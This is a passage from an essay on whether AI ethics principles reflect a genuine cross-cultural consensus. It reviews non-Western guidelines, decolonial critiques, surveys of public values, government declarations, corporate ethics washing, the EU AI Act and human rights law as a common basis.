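Official texts contain traces of these traditions. Hongladarom and Bandasak (2023), in *Non-western AI ethics guidelines*, call the documents they surveyed "superficially universal" because they use the language of Western guidelines but contain distinctive elements underneath. Many tell developers to be ethical without saying what that involves. A Chinese guideline lists harmony as a principle. The first principle in Thailand's guidelines is that AI should make the country more economically competitive, which Hongladarom attributes to decades of official talk about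 development. UNESCO's recommendation on AI includes a clause on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". According to a member of the drafting group whom Yilma cites, the drafters added it to accommodate Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Few governments would object to the clause, and it is hard to say what any would do differently because of it.

### Who wrote the consensus

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, offer a political explanation of why lists of AI ethics principles look alike. They use the term "coloniality" for relations of power that outlast colonial rule, and they distinguish metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which have less. On their account, governments and companies in the metropoles write the norms for AI, and other countries adopt them. The absence of African and South American countries from early surveys of guidelines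 would then have helped produce the consensus.

Mohamed and colleagues' clearest case is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not think it reflected their interests and priorities. Mohamed and colleagues have a similar worry about the OECD's AI principles, that countries joining late may find the terms already set and may copy rules that don't suit their needs. They also describe how Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in Britain and the United States, partly because data protection was weaker there. If Nigerians and Kenyans wanted stronger protection, their complaint was about power, not about the value of privacy.

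The Osaka case can be read the same way. The three governments objected to who would benefit from free movement of data, which a government can do while sharing every principle on the OECD's list. Where a principle came from also doesn't show who holds it now. Anti-colonial movements, for example, took up the language of rights and used it against the powers that had spread it. Mohamed and colleagues admit that talk of metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest", and that critics risk speaking on behalf of the oppressed.

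Still, if poorer countries sign because refusing would hurt them, their signatures are weak evidence of what their people think, which makes direct evidence about people's values more important. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) adds that the problem is practical as well as philosophical, since governments may reject existing rules as another form of colonialism.

### Asking people

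The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors around the world tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. For instance, the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

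Both the shared preferences and the clusters are weak evidence about AI ethics principles. The visitors were self-selected, and many were young, educated men with internet access, who may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. The crash scenarios also forced a choice that no guideline recommends making. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by age. A person who clicks to save the child can still think that a car company should not rank people by age.

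A better test would ask people about the principles themselves, as Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They recruited 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and then chose between two systems eleven times. Each system came with four of the eleven principles from the Zurich survey, reworded in plain language. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each principle mattered to people. The table gives their estimates for the principles that mattered most, on a scale where solidarity, the least popular principle overall, is zero in the combined sample.

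| Principle | All four countries | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

American participants differed significantly from the average only in giving more weight to trust. Chinese participants gave much less weight to privacy and to avoiding harm, and put fairness and transparency first. At first sight, this supports the claim that privacy is a Western concern.

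The effects are small, though. A score of 0.23 means that about 56% of people would choose a system that offers privacy over one that offers solidarity, all else being equal. The Chinese participants also came from a different survey panel and gave lower weight to most principles, as we would expect if they had answered less carefully. Inattention alone wouldn't move privacy from first place to fifth, but the Chinese estimates are close together and have standard errors of about 0.03, so the order of the principles is uncertain.

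The imagined setting affected participants' priorities about as much as their country did. Those who imagined medical treatment gave avoiding harm 0.15 more weight, almost exactly the amount by which Chinese participants gave it less, and those who imagined a loan application put fairness first. People in the same country also differed from each other. When participants were sorted into four groups by their choices, the largest, at 47%, showed no clear preference except for developers taking responsibility when things go wrong. Carroll and colleagues estimate that this group included about 64% of Chinese participants and about 35% of Australians. They suggest that people in this group trust institutions to handle the ethics, though these participants may also have found the task dull.

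Every participant read the same description of each principle, and the one for privacy included the words "user privacy is respected". The survey therefore measures priorities but can't show whether people understand a principle differently, for example by thinking that privacy belongs to a family. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Lost in Translation*. They interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico and Jamaica, and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

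The experts described privacy as something that families and communities negotiate together. One said of Māori culture that "we talk about us, rather than I", and one complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. They saw transparency more as a way to build trust and hold someone accountable than as technical disclosure. For example, when nobody could explain how an AI tool for farmers predicted rain, the farmers grew uneasy about sharing their data. To the experts, fairness meant equity in access and representation, since "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it".

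These are the best recent examples of a shared word with different meanings, but the study can't show that culture explains the differences. Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 of the 62 people they approached, including one each from the United States and France, two from New Zealand, and none from China, India or Japan. Their question also invited experts to look for something distinctive about their culture. With so few Western participants, we don't know whether experts in Berlin or Chicago would have given similar answers. They might well have done so on transparency and fairness, since the Zurich survey found similar readings of both. Collective privacy is the strongest candidate for a real cultural difference, because it would change who has the right to say no.

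The experts did not reject the five values either. Oguine and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in putting shared values into practice locally, and they warn that their participants do not represent whole cultures.

Large polls have better samples but less precise questions. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies, and 70% of all respondents thought that AI needs regulation. The large gap in trust need not come from different values. Someone who lives far from a doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than someone who can easily see one, and might trust it more for that reason, even if both want the same things from it.

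### Chinese and European texts

Chinese and Western AI principles overlap, although commentators often treat China as the main alternative to Western AI ethics. In 2019 the Bangkok Post's *Will AI be guided by Western or Asian values* contrasted Western values such as individual rights, privacy and transparency with the harmony and cooperation called for in the new Beijing AI Principles. Those principles also covered accountability, security and the benefit of all humankind. Later Chinese texts are even closer to European ones on the values that supposedly divide them.

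On autonomy, the European Commission's expert group asked in 2019 for "human agency and oversight". A committee under China's science ministry issued ethical norms in 2021 that say people have the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time, and to shut the system down. On privacy, the norms require respect for individuals' rights to know about and consent to the use of their personal information. Neither passage in the norms gives the family or the community a role in these decisions. If Confucian ethics shapes how Chinese people think about privacy, these clauses show little sign of it.

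The texts differ more on fairness. The European guidelines treat it mainly as avoiding unfair bias and giving people equal access. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 puts more emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI between countries, and it lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Many governments in Africa and Asia would recognise that concern from the dispute over the Osaka Track. This disagreement is about what states owe each other and doesn't affect whether a Chinese borrower would want an explanation for a refused loan.

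### Agreement for different reasons

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues at British and Chinese institutions argue that people overstate the divide between East and West, and that misunderstanding undermines trust more than fundamental disagreement does. They discuss China's social credit system, which Western commentators often see as a tool of political control and many Chinese people see as a remedy for fraud and broken contracts. They also point out that countries can cooperate on practical matters, such as safety standards, without agreeing on the values behind them. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from conflicting news coverage that values conflict. But it doesn't show that values are the same, since a person can understand social credit and still object to it.

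Yi Zeng, one of the co-authors, had already made a related case through Linking AI Principles, a project that collects guidelines and lets users compare them by topic. Zeng and colleagues argued in 2018 that the guidelines complement each other, because each leaves out topics that others cover. Younas goes further, finding "deep ethical convergence" in the project's collection of more than 100 frameworks. In Younas's view, people who approach fairness through equal rights, Confucian harmony or divine justice in Islam are still working on the same question. This conclusion comes from an interpretive reading of the project's topic keywords, so it is better evidence that the frameworks cover the same topics than that they agree on the answers. Younas also notes that many frameworks cite or echo one another, and treats this as dialogue between cultures. Some of it surely is, but a critic could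 call the same echoes copying.

Agreement could be real even if cultures never settle their deeper differences, according to the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that we need fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different beliefs, and that we can find these without identifying the one true morality. One way is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising candidate. For example, a Buddhist who protects privacy to prevent suffering and a liberal who protects it to preserve autonomy could both be part of such a consensus.

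Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which people keep only while the balance of power makes it prudent. In a consensus, each party has its own moral reasons to keep the agreement and would still keep it after gaining power. The decolonial argument matters most here, because if governments adopted the OECD's principles to please investors or powerful neighbours, they have a truce, even if their officials speak sincerely.

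The Rome Call for AI Ethics offers a rare chance to check whether agreement on AI principles is real across cultures, because its signatories hold different beliefs and most have little to gain commercially. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of Buddhist, Hindu, Shinto and other communities signed in Hiroshima in 2024. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

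The Rome Call fits Gabriel's idea fairly well. Leaders with incompatible accounts of God, the soul and the self signed it, and each could defend it from within their own tradition. But the Vatican and its partners wrote the text, and the Eastern leaders only endorsed it four years later. We also can't infer what millions of believers think from their leaders' signatures. The evidence of cultural difference is strongest for privacy, and there the Rome Call takes a side without arguing for it. It asks AI systems to respect the privacy of "users" and doesn't mention their families or communities.

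## Do governments and companies act on the principles they endorse?

Endorsing a text like the Rome Call is easy, so what a government or company does afterwards is better evidence of agreement than its signature. But many promises in AI ethics are too vague for anyone to tell from a signatory's conduct whether it has kept them.

### What governments promised

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Some of the details would make a difference to people. For example, organisations that build or use AI should give anyone harmed by its output enough information to challenge it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override or shut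 down a system that risks causing undue harm. The recommendations on national policy are looser. Governments "should consider" long-term investment in research and should review their rules "as appropriate".

The OECD's Recommendation on AI had 47 adherents by 2024, including the European Union, according to the OECD (2024). It is not legally binding, but the OECD regards it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. In its own 2024 review, the OECD concluded that they were doing so. This is weak evidence, because it is easy for a government to "consider" something.

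Ministers from the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, took up the same five principles in June 2019. The G20 (2019) statement describes them as "non-binding". In its annex, the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the policy recommendations, so the ministers endorsed the principles more firmly than the recommendations for what governments should do. Governments do reject international texts that they expect to harm their interests, as the dispute over the Osaka Track showed that same month, but none expected the AI principles to harm theirs.

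UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, that humans should not as a rule cede life and death decisions to AI, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states, including China and the United Kingdom, adopted it in November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. They agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis".

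The surveillance clause is one of the few that a government could plainly break. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the member states included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Those countries may have voted insincerely, or they may have read the clause differently. It defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can describe a city full of facial-recognition cameras as ordinary policing. In either case, the unanimous vote did not mean that member states agreed about such uses of AI.

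### Europe and the United States

The European Union and the United States both adhere to the OECD principles but have since moved in opposite directions. In 2019 Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, called the OECD text "a historic step", according to Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association. In September 2025, as the president's science adviser, he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

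Kratsios was consistent, because the OECD text gives no international body any control. The text also leaves room for very different domestic policies. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, and these bans have applied since February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for those uses. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and in December 2025 he told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation. The EU and the United States can each argue that their approach is the best way to get trustworthy AI, and nothing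 in the five principles shows that either is wrong.

Governments disagreed publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 60 of them, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government instead said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The first of these British objections is hard to count as a rejection of the statement's values.

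Britain did sign a more specific text the following year. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies that signed on 9 November 2026. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, even during training. Policymakers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

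An outsider could check several of these commitments, which is an improvement on a promise of transparency. Others are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether" a mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents would help. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The list of signatories doesn't show which governments had a chance to sign and declined, so the drop from 193 states to nine may not mean that support shrinks as commitments become more specific.

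The United States will also leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, its second withdrawal under Trump, as Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported. It was outside the organisation when the other states adopted the AI recommendation, and rejoined only under President Biden. A White House spokesperson quoted in Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025) blamed the agency's support for "divisive cultural and social causes". AI ethics does not seem to have been the reason, but the withdrawal will leave the country with the most advanced AI companies outside the body that oversees the most widely endorsed text on the subject.

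Officials who support the principles now admit that practice lags behind. UNESCO and Saudi Arabia held a forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, as saying that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority, Abdullah Alghamdi, called on countries to "turn shared principles into action" while fitting their policies to national priorities and cultures. The speed of AI, which Regner cites, can't explain why a government uses AI for surveillance it has agreed to avoid. Alghamdi's proposal is reasonable for a matter like family consent in medicine, but it would also let a government exempt itself from any principle by citing its culture.

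### The charge of ethics washing

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing suspect them of trying to delay regulation as well as gain trust. Hagendorff (2019) made an early version of this charge in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, after comparing 21 guidelines. He argued that companies' guidelines suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough, and that companies could point to their membership of the Partnership on AI whenever they wanted to stifle calls for binding law. He answered the question of whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development with "No, most often not".

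To prove that a company endorsed ethics principles insincerely, a critic has to show that it broke its promise and that it made the promise to win trust or head off a law, which usually requires internal documents or records of lobbying. A broken promise is not enough by itself, because the company may have meant it and then changed its mind or lacked the skill or money to keep it. Hagendorff approached the question from theory, so his paper is better at explaining why companies would be tempted to make insincere promises than at showing how many did.

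There is now much more evidence about how companies act, or at least about what they disclose of their conduct. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) draws on public information about 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026) gives further figures from the same research.

| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
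|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An environmental impact assessment | 11% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| An ethical impact assessment | 5% |
| A complaints mechanism | 2% |

Companies are much more likely to announce a strategy or a committee than to describe a procedure that would catch a harmful system. Of the companies with a strategy, 76% show no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of their AI training data.

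These figures measure only what companies disclose. Fowler writes that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the report shows only that 72% don't disclose any. Some probably assess their systems and keep the results private. Most of the companies also don't publish an AI strategy, and a company that has promised nothing can't be guilty of ethics washing. The figures are better evidence that principles haven't spread into ordinary business than that businesses are deceitful about them.

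### Two companies and the military

Google's principles are a clearer test because they once contained specific prohibitions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the certifications it needed.

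In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post explaining the change, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

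The charge of ethics washing only partly fits this history. Google seems to have given up business while the pledge stood, so the pledge probably affected its conduct. But nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, and Google dropped the prohibitions once it saw the strategic situation differently. It kept the general commitments, which almost nobody opposes and which are much harder to break.

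Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has kept similar limits despite serious consequences. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the ruling still stood in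 mid-November.

A company that accepts such a penalty probably means what it says, even if it also gains a reputation for integrity. Anthropic's limits were narrower than UNESCO's, however. Its limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he said, current AI is not reliable enough to control them. That objection might not apply to future AI. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier restrict lawful operations. If both sides were sincere, they agreed on much of the principle and went to court over who has the authority to apply it.

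### What developers do with a code

A company's leaders can believe in a principle and still fail to change what their engineers build. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a written code affects decisions. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, was then updating its code for the first time since 1992.

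The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, mostly drawn from questions developers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

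The ethics code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run more cleanly during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the ethics code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

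The experiment can't rule out a small effect, since each group had few participants. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder. It also tested the effect of only a single reading, whereas Elizabeth Seger's defence of principles depends on years of training and discussion within a profession. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal were willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more likely to be willing. Remembering a real case may guide people better than an abstract rule, although the students who mentioned Volkswagen may already have paid more attention to ethics.

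More recent research finds workplace obstacles that a questionnaire would miss. In the 2025 interview study of fairness requirements, practitioners often could not turn their concerns into something a team could measure. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention in organisations that reward product launches, and reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships they relied on. Both studies describe people who accept the principles but lack the means or authority to act on them, a problem that differs from ethics washing and needs a different remedy.

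### From guideline to law

Defenders of principles can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that guidelines may have done little by themselves but prepared the way for laws that do more. The privacy guidelines that the OECD adopted in 1980 are a precedent. Project DISCO notes that they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published non-binding guidelines for AI, with "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. To meet it, a person could approve each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide when and whether to use it. The guidelines also included a checklist for developers, with a question about whether the system had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation.

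The EU's AI Act made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

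This is strong evidence that one principle led to a more definite obligation, since the Act kept even the stop button. But that obligation is among the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the Act leaves most of the expert group's requirement on social and environmental well-being to voluntary codes. The outcome also depended on the EU's willingness to legislate. American officials endorsed much the same principles in 2019, but Congress passed no comparable law. There is therefore one example each for Hagendorff's worry that guidelines delay regulation and the defenders' hope that they lead to it.

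Laws also have influence outside the jurisdictions that pass them. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in laws or guidance, which at least helps them regulate the same thing. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's research, 13% of companies say they follow a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those companies cite the EU's AI Act.

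### Human rights as common ground

Some critics of AI ethics principles think human rights law already provides a better basis for agreement. More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and forbids discrimination. Courts in Europe, Africa and the Americas rule on regional human rights treaties. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, who campaign for stronger AI rules, argues that convergence around human rights is growing. It cites a 2021 report in which the UN human rights office called on states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law.

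Human rights law has a method for settling conflicts between principles, which lists of principles leave open. A state that limits a right such as privacy must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and show that the limit is necessary and proportionate. UNESCO's recommendation uses the same test for conflicts between its own principles. Courts can apply the test to real disputes. In 2019, police in Moscow used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. The ruling gave privacy a definite meaning for one use of AI, but it had little effect on Russia, which by then had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

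The Council of Europe has also written the first international AI treaty that would bind the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the early signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, but did not have enough by the end of 2025. Its obligations are also limited. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to address the risks from other companies. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, which would exempt much of the surveillance that critics most want to stop.

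States dispute rights as well as principles. China signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States has not ratified the companion treaty on economic and social rights. Most of the national AI strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read don't make human rights a goal. Judges also disagree about what counts as a proportionate limit on a right, and a bank can't work out from the right not to suffer discrimination which standard of fairness to use. The advantage of rights law is that a court with jurisdiction can give a binding answer, at least where the state obeys it. Asia, home to more than half of the world's people, has no regional human rights court.
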